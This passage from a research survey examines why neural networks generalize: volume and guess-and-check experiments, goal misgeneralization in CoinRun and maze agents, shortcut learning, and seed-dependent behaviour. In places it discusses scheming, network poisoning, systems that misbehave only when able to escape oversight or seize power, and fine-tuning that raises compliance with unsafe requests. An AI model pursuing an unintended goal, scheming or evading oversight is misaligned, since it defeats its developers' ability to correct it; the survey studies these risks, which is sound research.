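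The two sets of samples were very similar. The same few dozen functions, out of the 10^30, made up 90 percent of the probability under each method. A given function's probabilities under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples covered 99.96 percent of the random draws and 97.7 percent of the SGD runs. SGD got 1.88 percent of the test images wrong on average, and the random draws got 1.61 percent wrong.

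The match across 913 functions is less detailed than it looks. Mingard and colleagues found that some images were much harder than others, and that mistakes on different images were roughly independent. The probability of a function, which here is a list of answers for 100 images, is then about the product of the probabilities of each answer. SGD and random sampling could therefore agree on hundreds of functions because they agree on which images are hard.

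The results were similar for photos of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD. When the researchers changed the architecture of an image network by adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, the function with the fewest errors became more likely under both random sampling and training.

SGD and random sampling gave different results when a fifth of the training labels were random. SGD's error rose to 13.4 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the random draws. Functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3 percent of the random draws, but only 24.3 percent of the SGD runs. So SGD found nearly all the functions that random sampling produces often, along with many that random sampling almost never produces.

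Mingard and colleagues explain this by differences in volume. If one function fills vastly more of parameter space than another, a search is likely to find it first, whatever the details of the search. They compare this to the evolution of RNA, which tends to reach the shapes that the most sequences produce. With corrupted labels, the functions that fit differ less in volume, so the details of the search matter more.

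Batch size, step size and the loss function can affect the error even with clean labels. With one common loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent, and then making the steps four times larger lowered it to 2.14 percent. With another loss, larger batches reduced the error. Mingard and colleagues regard these as second-order effects that help explain why one network does somewhat better than another, but not why networks generalize at all.

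This design can only measure common functions. A function that SGD finds once in a billion runs would probably not appear in a million. The experiment defines a function as a list of answers to 100 images, so two networks that agree on those images count as the same function even if they disagree on every other input. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment did not compare the two methods on unfamiliar inputs.

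### Training by guessing

Peleg and Hein, whose experiments are described below, object that the Gaussian approximation requires infinitely wide networks. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) avoided the approximation by drawing random weights until a network classified every training image correctly, which they call "guess and check". They found that these networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD. They proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which is that networks generalize mainly because good solutions take up more of parameter space than bad ones.

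If each guess had a 50% chance of getting each label right, matching 32 yes-or-no labels would take about four billion guesses. According to their slides, Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes, such as two different digits. The network had more than 10,000 parameters, enough that it could fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. For larger training sets, they used searches that change one weight at a time or try random changes near the best solution so far. The networks found this way generalized about as well as those trained with SGD, but Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, because these searches don't sample solutions at random.

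Teney, Hartmann and colleagues note that the guess-and-check result also holds with a different loss, but not with an architecture they built to have no bias towards simple functions. Random sampling therefore finds functions that generalise well only when the architecture makes them common.

How closely guessing matches SGD also depends on which networks are compared. A network that classifies an image correctly by a wide margin has a lower loss than one that barely does. Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, after rescaling the weights so that large weights alone could not lower the loss. Without this restriction, they say, SGD would do "much much better" than guessing, because most networks found by guessing have higher losses.

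Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than engineers normally use. These weights make the outputs so large that the loss almost vanishes once the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then become tiny, and SGD effectively stops while some of those images are still close to the boundary between classes.

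Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn from the wide range, SGD averaged 83.6 percent on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8 percent. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent. Guess and check did not improve with the standard weights, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which label these networks output.

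They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already got every training image right, but further training improved nearly all of them on new images, and they ended up about as good as networks trained from an ordinary start. This is stronger evidence than a difference in average accuracy, because it shows SGD moving from typical solutions to better ones among the networks that fit the training images. SGD therefore does not sample those networks evenly.

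These findings may be compatible with the close match that Mingard and colleagues saw. Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 training images, while Peleg and Hein used 16, and the match became closer as the number of images rose from 1,000 to 20,000. Their closest matches also came when the random networks had to give outputs near 1 or −1 on the training images. Peleg and Hein only required their random networks to put each training image on the right side of the boundary, which many networks that barely fit can do.

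### Wider and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein also changed the size of the network, which let them separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the architecture. If a change in size affects both SGD and guess-and-check in the same way, the architecture is probably responsible. If it affects only SGD, the optimizer must be contributing to the effect.

Widening the network improved SGD's results but made little difference to guess and check. The probability that random weights would fit the training images stayed about the same. Belrose and Pope had cited the success of wide networks as evidence against counting functions. That argument still holds, but in these experiments the benefit of width came from SGD, not from a larger volume of good solutions.

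Adding layers made guess and check perform worse, while SGD got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture. They don't conclude that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do very well with more data. Guess and check is too slow to test in that setting.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies the same question in a simpler model, matrix factorization, where a product of several matrices has to reproduce a partly observed matrix. It proves that guess and check generalizes worse as the matrices get wider and better as depth, the number of matrices multiplied together, increases. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect of depth in image networks, so how size affects random solutions seems to depend on the model and the task.

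Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, ask whether optimizers "need to be secret geniuses" for networks to generalize. They extend the theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues about narrow teachers and wide students to deep ReLU networks whose weights can take any value in a range. Suppose a network of width w and depth d explains the data, and we draw a network of width W and depth D at random from those that fit n examples. Leaving out logarithms and constants, its error is then at most about

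wdWD / n.

Any exact setting of continuous weights has zero probability, so Madhow and Wang had to show that the small network still gives nearly the same outputs when all its weights change slightly. Its copies inside the large network then fill a region with nonzero volume. In their bound, doubling the width W only doubles the number of examples needed, even though it roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

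They also allow for wrong labels, which the random network also has to fit. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error bound is roughly Wε. For a network 1,000 units wide with one wrong label in a hundred, the bound is more than 1, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem shows that good generalization doesn't require a clever optimizer when a small network explains the data.

### Measuring the volume around one network

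Researchers can estimate the volume of the region around a trained language model where its predictions stay nearly the same, even though finding such a model by guessing parameters at random is hopeless. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters. They picked a random direction in parameter space and measured how far the parameters could move before the model's predictions changed by more than a small fixed amount. They repeated this for many directions and combined the distances into a volume, weighted by the distribution of initial parameters.

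The estimated probability that random starting weights would land in this region is about one in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits.

The true probability could be much higher than the estimate. In n dimensions, volume grows with the n-th power of distance. With 31 million parameters, a direction in which the weights can move one percent farther therefore contributes about 10^134,000 times as much, before weighting by the distribution of starting weights. The directions in which the weights can move farthest make up most of the total, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose raised their estimates by using the optimizer's records to sample more often in directions where changing the weights probably had little effect on the network, but they don't know how close they are to the true value.

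Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image network with 3.4 million parameters, once normally and once with the poisoning method of Huang, Goldstein and colleagues. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The difference appeared even when they measured volume using ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. The researchers hope such measurements will eventually help detect scheming.

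For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed only after about 30,000 steps, around the time the poisoned network's performance on held-out images fell sharply behind. Volume generally shrinks as a network learns, and the poisoning had slowed learning. So a small volume can mean that a network has learned a lot or that it generalizes badly. The only networks in the study that generalized badly were the poisoned ones, which had to learn wrong answers on top of the right ones. A network that fails on new inputs because it learned a simple shortcut doesn't have to learn these extra answers, and might have a larger volume than one that learned the intended rule.

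Scherlis and Belrose think it is probably false that SGD samples exactly from the posterior. One reason is that gradient descent settles fastest in the directions where the loss is steepest, which distorts the distribution of weights within a region. They find a weaker version more plausible. For two regions A and B that both fit the training data, the odds that training ends in A rather than B are

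P(A)/P(B) = [V(A)/V(B)] × [D(A)/D(B)]

where V is the probability that random starting weights fall in the region, and D is the average factor by which training changes the density of networks there. The strong hypothesis implies that the second ratio is 1 when the two regions have the same training loss. The weaker one requires only that the first ratio matter more.

Suppose SGD favors B over A by a factor of a thousand. A is still far more likely if it has 10^20 times the volume of B, but B is a hundred times more likely if A has only ten times the volume. This may be why volume explains so well which of 10^30 possible functions Mingard and colleagues found, while SGD still makes a large difference among networks that generalize to some degree. Hubinger guessed that the disadvantage of non-schemers might be anywhere from ten bits to ten thousand. At ten bits, a bias in SGD could easily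 reverse the odds. Current volume estimates could not determine the size of this disadvantage, because individual measurements for the same network vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude.

### Guessing near a pretrained language model

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict a large body of text, then train it further for particular tasks. Guessing weights works much better in this second stage, which starts from weights that are far from random.

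Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added a little random noise to every weight of pretrained models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They measured how often the noise improved a model's score on a task by at least a given amount. Such improvements were very rare in small models and became more common as model size increased. Most of the improved models were specialists, because noise that helped on one task tended to hurt on others.

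Gan and Isola replaced gradient descent in the second stage of training with random guessing. They made random changes to models of up to 8 billion parameters, kept the 50 best versions, and combined their answers by vote. On mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry tasks, this mostly matched or beat standard methods that used the same amount of computation for training. The comparison somewhat favors guessing, because the models trained by standard reinforcement learning answered each question once, without a vote. Some of the gains came from better formatting of answers, not better reasoning.

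Gan and Isola found a similar pattern in a small network that learned to continue curves. Without pretraining, small random changes to its weights had almost no effect on its predictions. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, these changes produced many different continuations, some of which fit a new straight line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted the line almost perfectly, and random changes could not improve its prediction.

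The region around a pretrained model depends heavily on what the model has learned. Researchers would have to measure volume near the pretrained weights to predict the results of later training from it, because they can learn little about that region from the distribution of random starting weights. Gan and Isola compared scores, so they did not test whether gradient descent and guessing lead to the same behavior. A randomly altered model and a trained one can solve the same number of mathematics problems and still respond differently to a request unlike anything in the tests.

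## Experiments on whether the simple rule is the intended one

A preference for simple functions helps people only when the simple function is the one they want. Researchers can test whether it is by building a task in which two rules fit the training data equally well, training a network on it, and observing what the network does where the rules disagree. The best-known such task is a video game about collecting a coin.

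### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right while avoiding obstacles, some of which move. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so agents can train on any number of different ones. Agents trained on enough levels played unseen levels almost perfectly. But in every level, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same moves.

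Langosco, Koch and colleagues separated the two rules in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random starting points behaved the same way.

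*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. The remaining levels include those where it died or got stuck on the way. A coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can get it without aiming for it. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, and the trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

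"Go to the right-hand end" could mean either keep moving right or get to the wall. Langosco and colleagues used agents with two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end wall than elsewhere, and they did not clearly change when a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor had been aiming for the place where the critic's estimates were highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

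### Evidence for both sides

The result supports the critics of counting arguments in one respect. A person can describe the real agents' behavior in two words, unlike that of a random function that fits the training levels.

It also supports the people who worry, because the agents kept their skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal, even though the reward was correct in every training level. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal can be easier to learn because it uses simpler features or gives the agent more frequent signs of progress. The second reason may explain another of their games, in which an agent earns rewards for opening chests with keys. In training, chests were twice as common as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.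 Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

The coin problem was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably, and more randomization helped further. One reader of an early version of their graph estimated that this 2 percent cut failures by about two thirds. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

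Other tasks needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. As they gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In both tasks, fixing the problem also required knowing what to vary. The original 100,000 coin levels differed in layout, obstacles and difficulty, but none of those differences could distinguish the two rules.

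### When rare examples are not enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when training can fail to correct a wrong goal despite including a few levels that distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose a mouse earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in one maze out of 10,000. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.0001 in average reward. If training gets only within 0.001 of the best possible average, it may never correct this. In general, if the share of levels that distinguish two goals is no larger than the shortfall in average reward that training tolerates, some policy will pass training and pursue the wrong goal afterwards.

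The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on the inductive bias. In Elliott and colleagues' experiment, for example, the mouse went through a corner-seeking stage that had a lower learning coefficient than its final policy.

To remedy this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a second program search for levels where the agent's reward falls furthest short of the best possible. If the agent ignores the cheese, the program will keep moving the cheese away from the corner, so high rewards on easy levels no longer obscure the loss. The researchers proved that a policy within ε of the best achievable result on this test is also within ε of the best possible reward for any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, current versions of the method made the failure less common but did not eliminate it.

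The proof assumes that the second program can produce the levels that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct in those levels. These conditions are easy to meet in the cheese example. For a system that would take power if it could do so safely, developers would have to stage an opportunity that the system could not tell from a real one.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the coin agent without any new rewards. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, and their algorithm compared these with the training levels. It produced two guesses about what the reward had been for: reaching the end of the level or getting the coin. A person looked at a picture of each and chose the coin. After further training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 65.42 percent for an agent that pursued both guesses equally, without the person's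 choice. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's proprietary method, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. But the experiment suggests that listing the rules that fit and asking a person to choose can work when the list is short and includes the right one.

### A corridor with one coin

In 2026, Levine reduced the coin game to a mathematical problem. An agent in a one-dimensional corridor learns to imitate perfect play, and the coin is at the right-hand end in all but a fraction ε of the training episodes. The task is to calculate the probability, over random starting weights, that the agent will go right when the coin is on its left. For linear policies, which add up weighted inputs, Levine reports that the answer is already a theorem: the way the input is encoded determines which rule the agent learns, regardless of the starting weights.

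A small case shows how this can happen. Let d be the number of steps from the agent to the coin, counted as negative if the coin is on the left. The agent receives two inputs, a constant 1 and the number kd, where k depends on the unit of distance. It moves right if

u + vkd > 0

where u and v are its weights. The first weight can represent "always go right", and the second can represent "go towards the coin". Suppose ε is zero. The coin is then always at least one step to the right in training, and either weight alone is enough to fit the data.

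Gradient descent on the logistic loss, the usual loss for such problems, makes both weights grow forever, but their ratio approaches the one that keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the boundary between left and right. Here that ratio is v/u = k, so the agent's decision depends on the sign of 1 + k²d. If the coin is one step to the left, d is −1. The agent then walks away from the coin when k is 1/2, because the expression equals 3/4, but towards it when k is 2, because the expression equals −3. The training episodes and the method are the same in both cases, and only the unit of distance differs.

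If training went on long enough, one training example with the coin a step to the left would correct this agent for any k. The weight u would become negligible beside v. A few percent of random levels helped the real agents in a similar way, but their networks are not linear. Levine says the standard approximations for infinitely wide networks follow the linear result under certain assumptions. For networks of finite width, the problem is open for every value of ε, even for a network with only two hidden units that is never trained on a misplaced coin.

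### Shortcuts

Image recognition researchers had already met the same problem. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues collected many cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They define a "shortcut" as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did much worse on images from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize which hospital an image came from, partly from a metal marker that technicians place on the patient, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more cases than others.

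In the same year, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, by Harshay Shah and colleagues, studied how strong this preference can be. The researchers built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photo of a vehicle in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so a network could use either half to tell the two classes apart. The trained networks used only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, accuracy fell to about chance, but when they shuffled the vehicles, it hardly changed.

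The networks did not use both halves, even though two clues are more reliable than one. In other experiments, Harshay Shah and colleagues found that networks could rely on the simplest feature even when a more complex one predicted the labels better. This also raised the error on ordinary test data. Averaging several networks did not reliably solve the problem, presumably because they all preferred the same feature.

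It can also be hard to tell which rule a network has learned. An experiment from 2021 suggested that some language-processing networks prefer rules based on the hierarchical structure of a sequence. *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder* tested a wider range of possible rules in 2023 and found that transformers had no such preference and instead favored counting. Wang and Murfet's bracket networks also mostly counted. Experimenters can only detect a preference for rules they have thought of, so an agent that appears to follow the intended rule may be following another that agrees with it on every test.

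More varied training data often help. MIT researchers trained image classifiers on datasets of equal size that showed objects from fewer or more viewpoints. According to MIT's *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?*, the networks trained on more viewpoints were better at recognizing objects from new viewpoints. If every photo of a particular car shows the front, a network may fail to recognize the car from the side, and millions more photos of the front won't necessarily fix that.

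### Changing how simple the rule is

Since shortcuts are usually simple, one could try to weaken the preference for simple rules. Teney and Hartmann traced that preference in untrained networks to components such as ReLUs, which engineers can replace. Later, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025), Teney and others used a program to search for the activation function (the operation a unit applies to its summed input) that worked best on each of several kinds of task.

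For image classification, the best activation functions it found were nearly identical to ReLU and a smoother variant called GeLU, so simplicity bias seems close to ideal for ordinary image tasks. Functions that favored more complex rules did better on some other tasks, including cases of shortcut learning and arithmetic problems on which networks often memorize the training examples long before they learn the general rule.

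So the best level of simplicity depends on the task. The close match for images could be partly because engineers adopted ReLUs largely for their results on image tasks. A weaker preference for simplicity is not a general fix for shortcuts, because complicated wrong rules far outnumber simple ones.

Other methods keep the simplicity bias but look for several rules at once. Armstrong and colleagues describe two. One trains several networks and penalizes them for relying on the same features. The other gives a single network several outputs and rewards the outputs for disagreeing on unlabeled examples. Either method could find both the digit rule and the vehicle rule, but someone would still have to say which is the right one.

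### Does the bias match what people want?

In their 2024 essay against counting arguments, Belrose and Pope drew a stronger conclusion from the success of neural networks. They wrote that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", because otherwise it would not be economically useful. A commenter objected that the bias almost certainly has nothing to do with human wishes as such. The commenter argued that people have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalize from its training data, and that when it generalizes badly, they work out what the data lacked, collect more and train again.

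Another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues illustrates why Belrose and Pope's claim can't be right if taken literally. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in the way. This would be a success if the designers had wanted the agent to seek yellow things, and a failure if they had wanted it to seek lines. The training data are the same in both cases, so which object the agent goes to can't depend on what the designers wanted.

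The claim could still be true in a weaker sense, if the rules people want tend to be the ones that networks find simple. There is some reason to expect this, because people also have to generalize from limited experience. They too must favor some simple rules, and they may want machines to follow the rules they find natural. The results on image classification fit this view. Examples of failure are poor evidence against it, because researchers designed the coin game's test levels and the digit-and-vehicle images to expose a conflict. These examples show that the rules networks find simple can differ from the ones people find simple, but not how often this happens.

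The economic usefulness of AI systems is weak evidence that networks usually learn the intended rule, since companies mostly sell the systems that work. A developer who trains networks on five datasets in turn and releases the fifth network has a useful product even if the first four networks learned shortcuts.

In a better test, people who know a task well, but know little about how neural networks fail, would collect training data for it. Researchers would train networks on these first attempts, without corrections, and test them on cases where the intended rule and its likely rivals give different answers. If the bias itself matches human intentions, these networks should follow the intended rule nearly as often as networks trained on data from experienced engineers. If the match comes mostly from the engineers' skill, the beginners' networks should follow the rule much less often, and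 the gap should shrink as the beginners see their networks fail. The published examples are not such a test, because nobody chose the tasks at random.

The answer matters for dangerous behavior because people can correct only the failures they see. Langosco and colleagues could expose a failure by moving the coin. But if a system misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity to escape oversight, developers may have no failures to learn from before the one that matters. In that situation, a bias that matched human intentions by itself would help much more than skill at choosing data.

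Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a way to measure how well the choice of data has worked. They give the example of a cow detector that relies on grassy backgrounds and fails to recognize cows on sand. Under their proposal, developers would replace the single training objective with many separate requirements, each with its own examples and its own error limit. They would train on some requirements and test on others, just as they now hold back some examples for testing.

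They also calculate how much testing this takes. The tests estimate the difference between how badly a system violates new requirements and how badly it violates the ones it trained on. Violations range from 0 to 1, and the method averages their squares. With their simplest method, about 4,800 new requirements with ten examples of each, plus the same number of examples for the old requirements, are enough to estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 99 percent confidence.

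The guarantee holds only if the new requirements come from the same source as the old ones. A team that never thinks of cows on sand will leave them out of both sets. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept this, and consider it an open problem how to choose requirements that faithfully express what people want.

### Predicting the rule from inside the network

If researchers could read a network's rule from its weights, they would not need to guess which unfamiliar situations to test. But they can be misled if they read only part of the network. Someone who examined only the coin agent's critic would have expected the agent to stay at the end wall, but the actor moved it straight through. Langosco and colleagues also mapped which parts of the screen most affected the critic's estimates. The wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the maps could not rule out that the coin mattered too.

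In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) take a more systematic approach. A circuit is a small set of units and connections that is mostly responsible for a particular answer. The researchers find the circuit a network uses for each kind of object, such as a dog or a house, in each of several styles of picture, such as photographs and sketches. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same kind of object in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different kinds of object.

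Banerjee and colleagues ranked 48 networks by this score and compared the ranking with the networks' accuracy on a style left out of training. The rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Three older measures compare the numbers passing through the network instead of its circuits, and the best of them reached 0.58. The 48 networks included four architectures, so part of the correlation may come from some architectures being better in general. Banerjee and colleagues proved that a network with perfect accuracy in every style must have stable and distinct circuits. They assumed, without proving it, that a higher score always means higher accuracy, and checked this against their data.

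The score predicts how accurate a network will be on new data, not which rule it has learned. A shortcut that works in every available style could also produce stable and distinct circuits. Wang and Murfet's work on brackets came closer to predicting the rule, but it relied on measuring trained examples of both rules. Comparing the coin agent's circuits across the original training levels might have revealed the same stable circuit for moving right in all of them.

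## Repeated training runs that agree in testing and differ elsewhere

When two rules fit the training data, a single training run shows only which rule the network learned that time. The coin agents ignored the coin whatever their random starting point, but some of Wang and Murfet's bracket networks learned counting and others learned nesting, although all trained on the same strings. To tell such cases apart, researchers train the same model many times and change only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The seed usually determines the starting weights and the order in which the network sees the examples. Researchers compare the runs on ordinary held-back examples and on *stress tests*, inputs on which rules that agree on the training data give different answers. If the runs score alike on the ordinary test but not on the stress test, the training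 procedure does not determine how the model behaves on the stress test.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back examples. One example in the paper is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how easily the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this rate, but not β and D separately. If the rate is 0.25 a day, β = 1.25 with D = 1 fits as well as β = 0.35 with D = 10. But at the peak, about 2 percent of the population has the disease in the first case and about 36 percent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting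 value of D.

Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data that every good model would pick up. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around a patch of skin they think is cancerous, and a network that predicts their diagnoses does better if it uses the ink. Every training run should therefore learn to use the ink and do worse on unmarked skin. When the training procedure is underspecified, some runs fail and others may not.

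### Stress tests in vision, medicine and language

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times with different random seeds. The runs got 75.9 percent of ordinary test photos right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. They also took a bigger model, already trained on a much larger image collection, and fine-tuned it 30 times. Those runs varied by 0.09 points on ordinary photos and 1.9 points on photos with altered contrast. A run's score on ordinary photos poorly predicted its score on the altered ones.

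The medical results were less clear. Ten networks that detect eye disease in photos of the retina varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test, probably not just because there were fewer of those pictures. Ten networks that identify skin conditions also varied more on some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of the difference. The variation looked systematic for only one skin type. Chance alone would produce a spread that large about 3 percent of the time, which is weak evidence because the researchers checked four types.

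Another medical model predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Staff often order extra blood tests at unusual hours for patients who need close monitoring, so a network can base its predictions partly on hospital routine. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three network designs. On a scale from 0 to 100, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the ordinary test. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed less relevant blood tests, the scores fell and spread out. In two networks that differed only in their seeds, these changes reversed decisions in mostly different cases. A network that never received the time of day did equally well on the ordinary test, so the others did not need to rely on it.

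D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models' scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. A stress test then measured how strongly each model associated professions with women, for example by having it rate the similarity between a sentence about a doctor and the same sentence about a woman or a man. The correlation between these associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. On a similar test with pronouns, models from the same pretraining run tended to give similar results, so part of the difference arose before fine-tuning.

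Some variation between runs comes from the limited size of the test. Two equally good models can score differently on a few hundred questions because each happens to get different ones right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates the size of this effect for two versions of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times on one task. The smaller version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated figure with unlimited test questions was 0.21. For the larger version, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between the trained models.

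### One hundred versions of BERT

The differences between runs can be much larger than this. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On the ordinary test, all 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of runs gave the same answer to an average of 93.1 percent of the questions.

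In the training data, a sentence that reuses another sentence's words usually follows from it, so a network can do fairly well by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails when word order matters. If the doctor visited the lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. The runs scored from 0 to 66 percent on pairs like this, where guessing would get 50, and from 4 to 76 percent on pairs with an added phrase, such as "the judge behind the manager".

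These scores are also evidence against the idea that training picks at random among all the functions that fit the data. A function that answered a thousand yes-or-no questions at random would almost always score between 45 and 55 percent. A run that scores 0 percent is following a rule, though the wrong one.

Many runs scored between the extremes, so the scores alone do not divide them into clear groups. But *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues that found two groups, one that made some use of sentence structure and one that relied on which words appeared. The two groups lay in separate basins of the loss, which are low-loss regions of parameter space with higher loss between them.

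### Grammar rules and abilities that depend on the seed

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studied small transformers that turn statements into questions. To make a question from "The cat can chase the dog that can't swim", a network can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Both rules give the right answer here. But for "The cat that can't swim can climb", the main-clause rule gives "Can the cat that can't swim climb?" and the first-verb rule gives "Can't the cat that swim can climb?".

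All the questions in the training data fit both rules. The data also included statements that the network only had to repeat, and Qin and colleagues changed these while keeping the questions the same. When no statement had a clause in the middle, as the second cat sentence does, none of the 50 runs learned the main-clause rule. When every statement had one, the runs strongly favored that rule. So the rule a network used for questions depended on the statements it was trained on.

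When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, the outcome could depend on the seed. Runs that stabilized scored either 0 or 100 percent on questions that distinguish the rules, so each had adopted one rule throughout. In other runs, scores on these questions kept rising and falling while scores on the ordinary test stayed stable. When the repeated statements used fewer than five sentence structures, the networks often memorized, applying the main-clause rule to structures they had seen but failing to extend it to new ones. Runs therefore end in one of the two rules only when the data are varied enough and training is stable.

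Older kinds of network were also sensitive to the seed. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), one design's accuracy at choosing the first word of a question ranged from 17 to 90 percent across seeds.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the grammar experiment with networks of different sizes, using 80 seeds for each size. Most three-layer networks scored around 70 percent because they were too small to apply either rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored 0. The deeper networks each applied a rule more consistently, but they did not all apply the same rule.

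Abilities can depend on the seed in the same way. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained it on different mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 different resets for each mixture. When 5 percent of the data were questions, most runs scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10 percent questions, some runs still scored close to zero, while others reached at least 25 percent, the score for guessing. When more than 20 percent of the data were questions, every run scored about 25 percent or higher. A model three times as large reached that level in every run with only 10 percent questions.

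The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the test questions instead of the share of correct answers, so strict scoring alone did not create them. The loss on the training data did not split into two groups. Someone who trained one model of each size might therefore think an ability had suddenly appeared at a certain size, even though some seeds would have produced it in a smaller model.

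### Refusals, rewards and stated reasoning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two chat models on harmless instructions and then gave them 440 unsafe requests. They repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds for each combination of model and data. The largest gap was between a run that complied with 73 percent of the requests and one that complied with 82 percent, though part of this gap came from randomness in generating the answers. In every combination, fine-tuning made the models substantially more likely to comply, and the seed affected only the size of the increase.

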